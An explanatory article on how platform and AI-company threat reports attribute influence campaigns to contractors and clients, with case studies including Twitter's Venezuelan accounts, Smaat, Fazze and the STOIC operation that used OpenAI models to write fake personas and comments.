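# Attributing influence campaigns run through commercial contractors and AI tools

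## What a threat report claims when it attributes a campaign

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. Governments, political parties and companies run some of these operations with their own staff and hire contractors for others, such as marketing agencies, public relations firms or technology companies. Social media platforms search their own services for such operations, remove the accounts and publish threat reports describing the misuse they found. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published these reports since 2017, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). AI companies followed in 2024, starting with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that it has published such reports for two years. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published three reports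 in 2025 before *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Some threat reports rate how far an operation got, usually on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Its six categories run from operations that stay in one community on one platform to those that draw a policy response or a call to violence. The scale suits operations meant to go viral and fits others badly, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out. It doesn't show who was responsible. That is covered in the report's attribution, which is easy to misread.

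Suppose a hundred accounts on a social network, all with false names and photographs, praise a country's energy ministry. A marketing firm in the capital runs them, and the ministry may have paid the firm.

A threat report on this network could reach any of five levels of attribution. The most modest claim is that these hundred accounts belong together. Shared devices, or posts that go out within seconds of one another, can establish that without revealing the country. A claim about place needs evidence such as connection addresses, and it can be wrong even if the first claim is right, since a virtual private network (VPN) lets an operator in one country appear to be in another. To attribute the network to the firm and not just to the capital, the platform has to find a trace that points to this company and no other in the city, such as a staff member's real profile on the same phone as the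 fake ones.

Once investigators trace a campaign to a firm, they usually can't identify the client, because the firm has many customers. A ministry may have ordered the campaign, but so may the ruling party or an energy company that wants a licence. The firm may also have built it as a sample to show buyers. Even a public contract between the ministry and the firm doesn't show that the ministry ordered the campaign, since the contract may be for a website. Only something like an invoice for the campaign, or a message ordering it, would establish the client.

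The invoice would show that somebody with access to the ministry's budget bought the campaign, but not whether the state directed it, since that person may have acted alone. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) borrow a ten-step scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. It has separate steps for a state that only encourages an operation, one that coordinates it, one that orders it, and one whose officials run it without approval. To tell "coordinated" from "ordered", an analyst would generally need private records of who gave the commands. A threat report that blames a government also does not settle whether the state is legally responsible. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) separates the technical work of gathering evidence from the rules that decide whether a state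 is responsible under international law for what somebody did.

Real attributions stop at all of these levels. *PAPERWALL*, a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traces at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries to a Chinese public relations firm called Haimai. The sites' digital infrastructure was linked to that of the firm's official website, which is good evidence of the firm's involvement. Citizen Lab adds that the findings confirm the Chinese government's propensity to use such companies. That may well be right, but infrastructure links alone cannot show who paid for these sites.

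### Why platforms remove networks for deception and not for content

A platform can delete a hundred accounts without knowing who runs them. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior applies to groups of accounts that work together and use fake identities to mislead people about who they are, regardless of what they post. Gleicher, who headed cybersecurity policy at the company, explained why in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019). Most of what manipulation campaigns post isn't provably false, and it would be acceptable political speech if real supporters had posted it. Facebook later added a practical reason, which the Columbia Journalism Review covered in *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). Operators recycle real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share operators' memes, so a rule about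 content would catch real people as well as operators.

Facebook's 2019 policy set out different responses to different kinds of deceptive campaign. When a domestic, non-government campaign relied on fake accounts, Facebook would remove the accounts, pages and groups directly involved and describe the case in a regular report. It treated foreign efforts to manipulate debate in another country, and government operations against the government's own citizens, as more serious. For these, which it called foreign or government interference, the company promised to remove everything connected to the operation and to the people and organisations behind it, and to announce the removal at once. Penalties for spam and fake engagement for money could be as light as a warning. Gleicher also announced a permanent ban on any organisation that exists primarily to run manipulation campaigns, which is the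 most serious provision for contractors.

The wording has since changed. The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* shows an older definition of government interference as coordinated inauthentic behavior "attributable to a government actor". The current rule has no such category. It keeps foreign interference, which it defines by whether the operators are in a different country from their audience. If a ruling party hires a firm across the border to flood its own voters with fake comments, the operation counts as foreign interference even though the client is domestic. If a foreign ministry hires an agency in the same country as the audience, the operation does not fit the definition, although most people would call it foreign interference.

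Critics have found the focus on fake accounts both too broad and too narrow. After a US marketing firm recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters, Shannon McGregor of the University of North Carolina observed that campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting, so a staffed deception can be hard to distinguish from a keen volunteer effort. A leaked Facebook document about the Stop the Steal campaign, which preceded the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, said the company's emphasis on fake accounts had led it to fail to act against real people plotting an insurrection.

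### The kinds of evidence and who holds them

Anything beyond removal takes more evidence, most of which is not public. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for NATO's strategic communications centre and for Hybrid CoE, a European centre that works on hybrid threats such as covert influence, sorts that evidence into a grid of twelve boxes. One side lists open sources, proprietary sources held by companies, and classified sources. The other lists technical, behavioral and contextual evidence, plus a legal and ethical assessment, which amounts to a decision about whether to publish a name.

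| Kind of evidence | Examples | Who holds it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Connection addresses, devices, payments, web hosting | Platforms and AI providers, each for its own service; governments with a warrant; anyone, for public domain records | VPNs disguise location; unrelated websites share servers |
| Behavioral | Posting times, identical text, working hours | Anyone, for public posts; platforms, for closed groups and hidden accounts | Advertisers and genuine campaigners also coordinate |
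| Contextual | Language, who benefits, contracts, leaked files | Journalists and researchers; governments with secret sources | Operators can imitate someone else; several parties may benefit |

Technical evidence is the best of the three for tying accounts to one another, but a single trace can be almost useless. Smith and colleagues examined a Russian website whose internet address also served about 1,700 other sites, so a match on that address would be very weak evidence of a link. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had the same problem when they looked for sites that helped the Russian broadcaster RT get round an EU ban, so they counted a site only if it matched on at least two traces, such as a shared address and a shared Google Analytics account. Payments are better evidence than either of the other two kinds, since money is harder to disguise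 than posts. They are also the hardest to obtain, because platforms, payment companies and police have the records and outside researchers rarely do.

Behavioral evidence shows that accounts act together, and activity that follows office hours can hint at a time zone. Smith and colleagues suggest that signs of large resources, such as bought advertising or what looks like paid staff, may also support a finding that a state coordinated the operation. This inference is getting weaker. Anthropic reports that sophistication in hacking is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI now gives individuals abilities that used to require a well-funded team. The same should be true of fake personas and translated posts, which are much easier to produce than malware.

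Reports usually link a campaign to a client through context, which is the weakest kind of evidence. Pamment and Smith analysed 59 research reports published between 2017 and 2020, and 95% of them drew on geopolitical context or an analysis of the messages. But different countries often want the same things, and an operator can write posts that make a rival look guilty. In the invented case, the ministry benefits from the praise, and so does everyone whose business depends on the ministry.

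Unlike most evidence, contracts and leaked files can connect a firm to whoever paid it. Pamment and Smith would classify some of these documents differently, since they count economic ties as technical evidence. They say a platform's own technical analysis cannot establish the link between a public relations company and its client. That requires financial trails or private communications from outside the platform. AI providers see some things that platforms do not, such as instructions to the model and uploaded files, though these also have limits.

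This leaves outsiders dependent on the companies. Only 19 of the 59 reports made their own attribution, while 36 repeated someone else's, ten of them with some added evidence. Platforms often briefed a small group of approved researchers before a takedown, and the researchers then looked for public examples to support a conclusion already reached from other data. Three reports that name the same firm may therefore all depend on one platform's attribution. Checking has since become harder because platforms restricted researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025.

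When a threat report doesn't name a client, readers usually can't tell why. The company that published it may have no evidence, may fear a libel suit, or may want to keep selling in that client's country.

### What "linked to", "likely" and "high confidence" mean

"Linked to" commits an author to less than the other usual phrases. It could mean ownership, a shared server or one former employee. Pamment and Smith complain that writers use similar phrases, such as "individuals associated with" and "Kremlin-backed", without defining them. Sometimes the vagueness is justified. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, did not belong to the Russian government but probably acted on its behalf, and "backed" suggests that relationship without claiming more than the public evidence supports. "Consistent with" is also common. Anthropic describes its attribution of one hacking operation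 as consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Readers learn from this that the company agrees with others, but very little about how strong its own evidence is.

The terms "likely" and "high confidence" come from intelligence agencies. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adapts the 2022 framework for the company's own analysts. It takes its definitions from US practice and cites a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence means good information permits a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but too thin or too poorly corroborated to support high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary.

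"Likely" expresses a probability, and some governments assign percentage ranges to such words. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90% and "unlikely" means 25 to 35%.

An analyst can judge a conclusion likely because all the available sources support it, yet have low confidence in that judgment because there are few sources. A comparison table in Smith and colleagues blurs this distinction by putting several vocabularies on one scale from 0 to 100, where "likely" and "high confidence" both fall between 60 and 79. The table also gives Microsoft five grades of confidence, although the company's paper defines three. Smith and colleagues give sounder advice when they argue that any scale will do if the author defines each grade, and that different claims about the same network may deserve different grades.

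That advice matters a great deal for contractor cases. A careful report on the hundred accounts might state high confidence that they belong together, moderate confidence that the firm runs them, and low confidence that the ministry paid. If a report gives only a single "high confidence" at the top, readers may apply it to the last claim too.

In practice, most reports don't state a confidence level. Of the 59 in the 2022 study, eight stated high confidence, two medium and none low. The others that named someone responsible presented the attribution as fact, even when their authors acknowledged that they could not verify it independently.

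### Why clients hire firms, and how often

Pamment and Smith found that companies in public relations, marketing and strategic communication made up about 21% of the attributed cases in Disinfodex, a public database of platform takedowns. This was the largest single category, while governments made up 7%. Some of that gap must reflect the limits of platform data, since a firm leaves traces on the platform and its client may not.

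Deniability is the most commonly cited reason for governments to run influence campaigns through contractors. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, describes private firms as a way for states to gain reach and still deny everything, and Facebook in 2021 saw commercial operators as a smokescreen for the governments that use them. According to Deccan Herald's *Disinformation for hire*, the backlash against Russia's influence-peddling seemed to make other governments afraid of exposure while also showing them how powerful such operations could be. A contractor suits a client in that position because, if the accounts come to light, the client can say that it bought ordinary advertising and knew nothing of the rest.

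Governments also hire these firms for their skills. The firms create fake personas, choose audiences for targeted messages and use automated accounts to push topics into the trending lists, and few ministry press offices employ people who can do that. Meta now describes something close to a supply chain, in which influence operations pass work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries.

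There is less evidence about cost, although bulk fake engagement is certainly cheap. Researchers for the NATO centre once bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and reported them to the platforms, and a month later 80% of the accounts were still active. A full campaign with writers, personas and local knowledge costs more, but contracts rarely become public.

For the number of countries, the best available count is from 2020. Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021), in *Industrialized Disinformation*, a yearly survey from the University of Oxford, found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political actors in 48 countries. The same survey had found 9 in 2017, 21 in 2018 and 25 in 2019. It identified more than 65 firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in spending on them since 2009. (The project's web summary speaks of 48 "instances" of private companies, which would be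 a different measure; the full report consistently says countries.)

The survey team searched news coverage for terms such as "troll" and "sock puppet", discarded the least credible outlets, wrote up each country from the wider literature and had experts check the result. They worked directly in eight languages and relied on English-language coverage for more than thirty countries, so they will have missed cases. They suspect that the true spending is much higher. The survey covers only work for governments and parties, so it leaves out fake accounts run for commercial clients. The count rose from 25 to 48 countries, probably partly because the trade grew and partly because more people were looking. Platforms announced far more takedowns in 2019 and 2020 than before, and Bradshaw and colleagues say those announcements and journalists' investigations helped identify the firms. Any mistakes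 the platforms and reporters made also carry over into the count.

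## Twitter's mislabelled Venezuelan accounts, 2018–2019

Twitter made the best documented of these mistakes. In October 2018 it published an archive of accounts behind suspected foreign influence operations so that outside researchers could study them. According to Twitter, 3,841 of the accounts belonged to Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), and another 770 possibly came from Iran. Together they had posted more than 10 million tweets. In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts, about 6%, from the Russian set because it now believed that someone in Venezuela had run them.

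Twitter also disclosed other Venezuelan accounts around the same time, and the groups are easy to mix up.

| When | Accounts | Who Twitter thought ran them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 3,841 | The IRA |
| January 2019 | 764, aimed at Americans | Unknown operators in Venezuela who behaved like the IRA |
| January 2019 | 1,196, aimed at Venezuelans | An apparently state-backed campaign in Venezuela |
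| February 2019 | 228 of the 3,841 | A network in Venezuela instead of the IRA |
| June 2019 | 33, connected to the 764 | A commercial entity in Venezuela |

### What had pointed to Russia

Twitter's public posts don't explain why it put the 228 accounts in the Russian set. Company officials told reporters that the accounts resembled the IRA's in several ways. Bloomberg's *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that the operators had created them using the same relatively obscure internet phone provider as the IRA. The other similarities were probably in subject and style, since Twitter, when it disclosed the 764 accounts, described spammy content on divisive political themes and behavior like that of potential IRA accounts.

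According to *Venezuela*, an analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the accounts in that group posed as pro-Trump Americans or as journalists covering the president, and six used the same profile description word for word. IRA accounts had also posed as Americans. However, 97% of the accounts in the group had their language set to Spanish, although their profiles were overwhelmingly in English. This only hints at an operator other than the IRA, because an operator can choose any language setting.

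How much a shared phone provider proves depends on who else uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of IRA accounts signed up through one provider, and so did 40% of the fake accounts made in bulk by everyone else. A match would then multiply the odds that the IRA was responsible by only 1.5 (60 divided by 40). Three such matches would multiply the odds by about 3.4 if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because anyone who wants several hundred fake American voters needs phone numbers that don't give away the country, a political quarrel to join, and profiles that look like the people on one side of it.

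Twitter also said little about why it changed its attribution. Yoel Roth, its head of site integrity, wrote in February that "additional information" had let the company associate the accounts with Venezuela more confidently, but he did not say what the information was. In June, Roth (2019) added the 33 accounts in *Information operations on Twitter* and described them as directly connected to the 764. He wrote that there had been initial indications of the IRA, but further analysis suggested that a commercial entity originating in Venezuela had operated the 33 accounts.

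That sentence is Twitter's whole public case for a contractor. Roth named no company or client, offered no evidence, and gave no level of confidence beyond the word "suggests". It isn't clear whether he meant the 33 accounts or all 797, though ASPI takes him to mean all of them. Twitter also never said whether the same company had run the 228. It probably had, but this is again an argument from resemblance, based on the fact that those accounts came from the same country, posted for the same American audience and were also confused with the IRA's.

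### What the error did to the record of 2017

By the time Twitter withdrew the 228 accounts, other people had already relied on the wrong label. In 2017 the company had given congressional investigators a list of IRA accounts. Clemson University professors Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren used a social media monitoring tool to recover deleted tweets from the accounts Twitter had acknowledged. FiveThirtyEight published nearly 3 million of them in July 2018.

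Bloomberg's *Russian Trolls Amped Up Tweets for Pro-Trump Website's Content* (2018) counted 177,105 English-language posts from the accounts in the three weeks from 29 July 2017, three times as many as in the three weeks before the 2016 election. Tweets promoting stories from Truthfeed, a pro-Trump American site that specialised in inaccurate articles, made up at least 24% of the accounts' English-language activity on 31 July and about 95% by 22 October. These tweets linked to a second site, ReportSecret.com, which republished more than 50 Truthfeed stories a day.

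Bloomberg could not say why the troll farm had become so devoted to one website. The simpler explanation was that there were two operators. Linvill suspected a change of strategy, which was a sensible guess if there was only one. He said the Russians had spent a lot of time making their own content, and even had an art department, though they didn't need to because Americans were already producing plenty of divisive material.

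The finding spread quickly. The Hill's *Russian trolls had burst of activity for pro-Trump website* repeated the surge and the 95% figure. The surge also appeared in an exhibit that the Senate Intelligence Committee put up at a hearing in August 2018.

Bloomberg reported that Twitter's correction invalidated central portions of its article. The Clemson researchers said there had been no surge of IRA activity in mid-2017, and that an unknown group in Venezuela had run the high-volume accounts that posted the ReportSecret links. They began revising their database, which they were also using for academic papers. Nobody reported who was paying the Venezuelan group, if anybody was. The group may have had no client, since sending readers to a site full of copied articles is also a common way to earn advertising money.

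Bloomberg's 2018 article shows how easily a label can influence the reading of other evidence. It reported that one fast-moving account first tweeted at 2:40 p.m. St. Petersburg time on 27 July 2017, which was 7:40 a.m. in Caracas. The account fits the description of the 228, most of which came online in mid-2017, and either local time is plausible for the start of a shift.

*TexTrolls* (2019), a paper on detecting Russian trolls from their writing, appeared eight months after the correction but still gave the size of Twitter's Russian set as 3,841 accounts. It kept 2,023 accounts that tweeted mainly in English and did not say whether the 228 mislabelled accounts had been removed first. If they had not, its system may have learned to recognise some Venezuelan accounts as Russian.

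Outsiders could measure the damage because the tweets were public. Twitter's files did not show the account names, but the Clemson researchers had their own copy of the troll farm's output. They analysed Twitter's changes, found that the withdrawn accounts were central to the 2017 bulge, and could see what remained without them. If Twitter had published only a total, readers would have learned that it had reassigned 228 accounts from one country to another, but not that this had removed an entire finding. Twitter later stopped publishing such archives.

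However, nobody could check the attribution itself from public tweets. The researchers had sorted the tweets by Twitter's first label and then by its second, and they would have no way of knowing if the second is also wrong. Warren told Bloomberg that tying accounts to a particular actor is hard "even with all of Twitter's behind-the-scenes data". In his June post, Roth warned outside researchers against hunting for accounts that look like those in the archive, partly because this sweeps up real people with similar views. This is good advice, since Twitter had thousands of signals that outsiders lacked and had still mistaken one group for another that looked like it.

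### Facebook's removal of a Washington protest page

Facebook had faced a similar problem in July 2018 and was more careful about attribution, although its action still hurt real people. It removed 32 pages and accounts, including a page called Resisters, and reported two connections to the IRA (Facebook, 2018). A known IRA account had shared a Resisters event, and an IRA account had been an administrator of the page for seven minutes. The operators used VPNs and internet phone services and paid third parties to run their advertisements, which suggested they were trying to hide, but Facebook saw none of the Russian internet addresses that the IRA had sometimes used.

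Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, explained why the company would not name the IRA. Facebook and others had discussed the troll farm's methods so widely that a separate group could be copying them. An IRA account had been a page administrator for seven minutes, which he considered important but insufficient evidence, because authentic political groups had also interacted with IRA content. Any threat report that describes an operation's habits makes those habits less useful for recognising it later, because imitators can read the report too.

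Facebook had shared eight of the pages a day early with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* series leaned further towards attributing them to Russia. Its analysts pointed out that posts left out articles such as "the", as in "Trump regime is illegitimate". This is typical of Russian speakers, though it is also typical of speakers of other Slavic languages. The analysts conceded that unrelated actors might have watched the troll farm and learned from its mistakes. They also noted that American trolls recommended VPNs and internet phone numbers to one another to get round Twitter bans. That practice weakens the phone-provider link in the Venezuelan case too.

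Much of the public discussion left out these reservations. MPR News' *Facebook says it removed pages involved in deceptive political influence campaign* (2018) opened by describing a campaign "with links to the Russian government". Press Herald reported that lawmakers and experts were quick to blame Russia.

Resisters had created an event page for "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest against a white nationalist rally planned for August. When Facebook deleted the page, about 2,600 people had marked themselves as interested and more than 600 had said they would attend. According to The Outline's *Facebook deleted a real D.C. protest that began as a false flag*, local activist Brendan Orsinger had accepted an invitation to help administer Resisters after working with it on an earlier event. He added established groups to the protest page as administrators, and those groups did most of the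 planning and publicity while Resisters became less involved.

Facebook wrote that the legitimate pages had "unwittingly" built interest in the event. The organisers rejected this because they had known what they were organising and had used their own messages and graphics. "We are not influenced by any Russians," one of them told Gizmodo. Their replacement page initially had over 2,000 fewer participants than the original. Some were alarmed that Facebook treated concealment as suspicious, because Washington activists had routinely used VPNs and the Tor browser since the Justice Department sought the addresses of visitors to a protest website. Facebook told Gizmodo it had relied on more than the use of privacy tools, but would not say what else. The digital rights group EFF objected that the organisers never had a chance to dispute the claim of Russian connections.

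Facebook may well have been right about Resisters itself. The activists did not know who had created the page, and Orsinger had exchanged messages with the person behind it for seven months without meeting them. But the resemblance misled people about the protest. Suspicion of whoever opened the event page was not evidence against the groups that later ran it, and a reader who remembered only the Russian link would have mistaken a real demonstration for a foreign invention.

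### Why Twitter called Smaat's accounts "state-backed"

In December 2019 Twitter did blame a named contractor, the Saudi social media marketing company Smaat, which it permanently banned. Twitter's *New disclosures to our archive of state-backed information operations* attributes 5,929 accounts to a "significant state-backed information operation" originating in Saudi Arabia and describes them as the core of a network of more than 88,000.

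Published descriptions of the data differ. Responsible Statecraft (2019) put the accounts' output at more than 29 million tweets, while researchers at Stanford University, who received the data three days before the announcement, counted 32,054,257. The Stanford researchers described the 5,929 accounts as a random sample. Twitter called them the core of the network, but also said its data included a random sample of the wider network. Readers therefore can't tell whether "state-backed" referred to a political core or to a cross-section of everything Smaat did.

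Smaat did a lot of non-political work. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* lists Coca-Cola, Toyota and Dunkin' Donuts among the clients on the firm's website. Some accounts posed as ordinary people to defend Dunkin' Donuts in a dispute over an advertisement showing a hand gesture associated with the Muslim Brotherhood. Others attacked the governments of Qatar, Iran and Turkey, and thousands of tweets denied that the Saudi crown prince had any part in the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The accounts also carried automated religious posts, poetry and sports content, which made them hard to classify.

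Twitter said its internal technical indicators showed that Smaat appeared to have created, bought or managed the accounts on behalf of its clients, "but not necessarily with the knowledge of" those clients. The evidence for a connection to the state was Smaat's customer list. *Analysis of Twitter Takedown of State-Backed Operation* (DiResta, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) quotes the company as saying that it managed Twitter accounts for many Saudi government departments. The Business Standard's *Twitter suspends accounts linked to Saudi spying case* adds that the firm's website listed work for an investment conference organised by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The FBI had also accused a man of acting as a go-between for Saudi officials and two Twitter employees who looked up critics' personal data. According to a federal source, that man ran Smaat.

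This is much more than Twitter offered about the Venezuelan company, but it differs in kind from the evidence outsiders found on the 1,196 accounts aimed at Venezuelans. DFRLab found at least 4,000 tweets in that set from an app that automatically retweeted President Nicolás Maduro, and public domain registration records showed that the ruling party owned the app's website. The set also included a former account of the communication ministry. Anyone could check these two facts, which tied the accounts to the state or its ruling party without a marketing firm in between.

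Twitter did not explain why it called one contractor's work state-backed but not the other's. The likeliest explanation is the policy Roth set out in June 2019, which required "clear, verifiable associations" between accounts and state-affiliated actors before Twitter would publish them. Smaat had government customers, so Twitter could treat the firm as state-affiliated even if no official knew about the fake accounts. Twitter had disclosed no client for the Venezuelan company. Under that policy, the 33 accounts shouldn't have been in the archive, but Roth said he was including them to update the public on Twitter's attribution efforts.

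Twitter and ASPI still labelled these accounts state-backed. Roth's post introduces all six of that day's datasets, including the one made up of the 33 accounts, as "coordinated, state-backed activities". ASPI's page on Venezuela has the words "state-backed influence campaign" at the top, above a total of 1,993 accounts that includes the 797 for which Twitter never identified a state.

The label "state-backed" fits Smaat if it means that a firm with government customers ran the accounts and that the accounts took the government's side. Most readers will take it to mean that the government ordered the campaign, but Twitter's caveat about what the clients knew leaves that question open. Although Smaat's accounts also took the side of Dunkin' Donuts, another listed customer, Twitter did not describe the operation as backed by that company. The evidence of Saudi backing is stronger than this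 comparison implies, given the volume of political tweets and the firm's work for the state, but neither fact shows that an official ordered the tweets about Khashoggi.

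## STOIC and Fazze: the firm named, the client left open

In August 2021 Facebook named Fazze, an agency that had offered YouTubers money to disparage Covid vaccines, as the contractor behind a campaign. Facebook didn't say who had paid for the campaign or describe it as state-backed, as Twitter had described Smaat's. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, and OpenAI both named STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, but neither named the client. This time, two newspapers reported a week later that an Israeli government ministry had commissioned the campaign, which the ministry denies.

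### Fazze and its anonymous client

In May 2021 Léo Grasset, a French YouTuber with almost 1.2 million subscribers, tweeted that he had received a strange proposal to make a paid video disparaging the Pfizer vaccine. He said the company had a "colossal budget" and a client who wanted to remain anonymous, according to The Local's *French social media influencers offered money by foreign company* (2021). Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, received a similar email the same month. Haynes and Carmichael of the BBC reported that the agency Fazze wanted him to promote supposedly leaked data on deaths among people who had received the vaccine. Fazze gave a London address where it was not registered and soon closed its website, according to The Irish Times' *Influencers say Russia-linked PR agency asked them to disparage Covid jab*.

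Facebook said in its *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) that it had removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts from Russia that it linked to Fazze, and had banned the firm. The accounts mainly targeted India and Latin America, and to a much lesser extent the United States. Facebook found them after reading public reporting about the campaign's activity outside its services, so the influencers who spoke up probably led to the discovery.

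Descriptions of the firm vary. Facebook's full report calls Fazze a subsidiary of a UK-registered marketing firm, with operations conducted mainly from Russia, while Facebook's summary page says Fazze itself was registered in the UK. *Facebook removes Russian network that targeted influencers to peddle anti-vax messages*, a Reuters story in the Business Standard, names the parent company as AdNow and also calls it UK-registered. The BBC's Carmichael and Haynes call AdNow Russian-based. These descriptions are mostly compatible, since a company can register in one country and work in another, but reading only one of them would give the wrong idea of how British or Russian the business was.

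Facebook removed the accounts for foreign interference. Under its rules, this was not a finding about the Russian government, although headlines about a "Russian network" could easily make it seem like one.

The Associated Press described Fazze as working for an unknown client, according to KFF Health News' *Facebook Blocks Mysterious Russian Firm Behind Campaign Smearing Vaccines* (2021). *Facebook bans firm behind COVID-19 vaccine smear campaign* (Klepper, 2021) identified the targets as Pfizer and AstraZeneca. Russia was an obvious suspect because it was selling its own vaccine, Sputnik V, abroad, but any other rival manufacturer could have had the same motive. The Russian embassy in London said Russia had no interest in undermining the global fight against Covid, including vaccination with Pfizer's product, as quoted in the BBC's *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot*.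 This denial of motive doesn't help identify the client.

The client has not been publicly identified. The influencers dealt only with the agency, so they could say only that Fazze claimed to have a client.

### What Meta and OpenAI reported about STOIC

Outside researchers also found the STOIC network first. FakeReporter, an Israeli disinformation watchdog, identified hundreds of fake profiles on X and Facebook between November 2023 and February 2024, most of them directing pro-Israel messages at American politicians. DFRLab published findings on related accounts in February and March 2024. Meta says DFRLab's work on X prompted its own investigation.

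Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2024 (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts that originated in Israel and mainly targeted the United States and Canada. Its operators used fake and hacked accounts. Meta's automated systems had disabled many of these before the investigation began, and the operators replaced them with others probably bought from account farms. They also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

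The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. They commented on the pages of news organisations and public figures, including US lawmakers, and linked to the operation's own websites. Meta judged that AI had probably written some of the comments. Many comments had nothing to do with the posts, and real users often replied that they were propaganda.

OpenAI saw how the operators made the material. In *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), it reports that they used its models to write web articles and comments and to invent personas of a given age, gender and location. The operation's name refers to the founder of Stoic philosophy and the campaign's lack of an audience. In some cases the models wrote both an Instagram post and the replies beneath it. OpenAI could therefore say that its models had written comments, while Meta could only judge this likely. The operators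 also tried to use the models to research people who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, but the models refused to supply personal information.

The results were clumsy. One account replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music with a comment about Qatar "buying up" America. Several accounts shared the same computer-generated face, and sometimes two of them answered the same post.

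OpenAI listed four websites that posed as activist groups, among them United Citizens for Canada and The Good Samaritan. It sorted the content into six topics:

- criticism of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees
- warnings about "radical Islamists" in Canada
- accusations against pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities
- attacks on Qatari investment in the United States
- posts in Hebrew praising the Histadrut and its leaders
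- comments in English attacking India's ruling party, the BJP, and praising the opposition Congress party

The Indian campaign began in May, and OpenAI disrupted some of it within 24 hours. The operators also appeared to be preparing a campaign for Ghana.

OpenAI and Meta both thought the operation had reached few people. OpenAI put it in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, for operations that post on several platforms without outsiders spreading their content. Meta counted about 500 accounts following the Facebook pages and about 2,000 following the Instagram accounts. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers, but it included X, and many of those followers may have been bots. Meta's Facebook figure also leaves out followers of the fake personal profiles.

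Meta wrote that it had "found links to STOIC", while OpenAI wrote that "the network was operated by STOIC". Meta's wording is a much weaker claim, but Meta also banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, which it probably would not have done over a loose connection. Neither company gave a level of confidence or published its evidence for the link. In CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry*, a Meta spokesperson said the company had used "a combination of technical and behavioral indicators" but declined to elaborate because details might help others avoid detection.

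### The evidence outsiders could check

A week after Meta's report, FakeReporter published its own evidence linking the network to STOIC. FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) starts from The Good Samaritan, a site promoted by the network's fake accounts, with a map that marked American universities as safe or unsafe for Jewish students. The researchers searched for sentences from the site and found an older web address. The IP address behind it also hosted four other sites, including United Citizens for Canada.

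FakeReporter says these sites "unmistakably" belong to the same operator, which is too strong if it rests on the shared internet address alone. It had better evidence from another of the four sites, whose text mentioned "The Moral Alliance", one of the network's invented organisations, apparently by mistake.

The link to the firm came from source code that the operators had mistakenly left exposed on their websites. It contained a reference to an account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, and the user name closely matched the name of STOIC's chief technology officer. Two pieces of public code on that account were labeled "stoico_back" and "farm_back". The second was a basic tool for creating and managing social media users. Both have since been removed.

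This is good evidence of who ran the network, but it isn't a wholly independent discovery, because the researchers already knew from Meta which firm to look for. In principle, anybody can also put another person's name into code, though STOIC has not publicly disputed the finding. Calcalist's *Who's behind the Israeli startup blacklisted by Meta and OpenAI?* adds that the firm advertised a system that automatically wrote content, matched it to current topics and distributed it, which is close to what the two companies described.

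FakeReporter didn't identify who paid for the campaign in its report, although DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) lists the group with the New York Times and Haaretz as having written that the ministry funded it. FakeReporter's director, Achiya Schatz, told the Times that Israel had run the operation, but the report contains no evidence of this, so the claim about the client depends on the two newspapers' reporting.

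### The reporting on the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs

Both newspapers published on 5 June 2024. The New York Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), says that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs commissioned the campaign, allocated about $2 million to it and hired STOIC. The ministry is responsible for ties with Jews abroad. The reporters relied on four current and former members of the ministry and on documents about the campaign.

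They also traced its start to October 2023, weeks after the Hamas attack, when dozens of Israeli technology start-ups received messages inviting them to become "digital soldiers". Members of several ministries attended a first meeting in Tel Aviv, where organisers told participants they could run digital campaigns for the country, according to recordings. One official said the government might have hired other companies for further campaigns.

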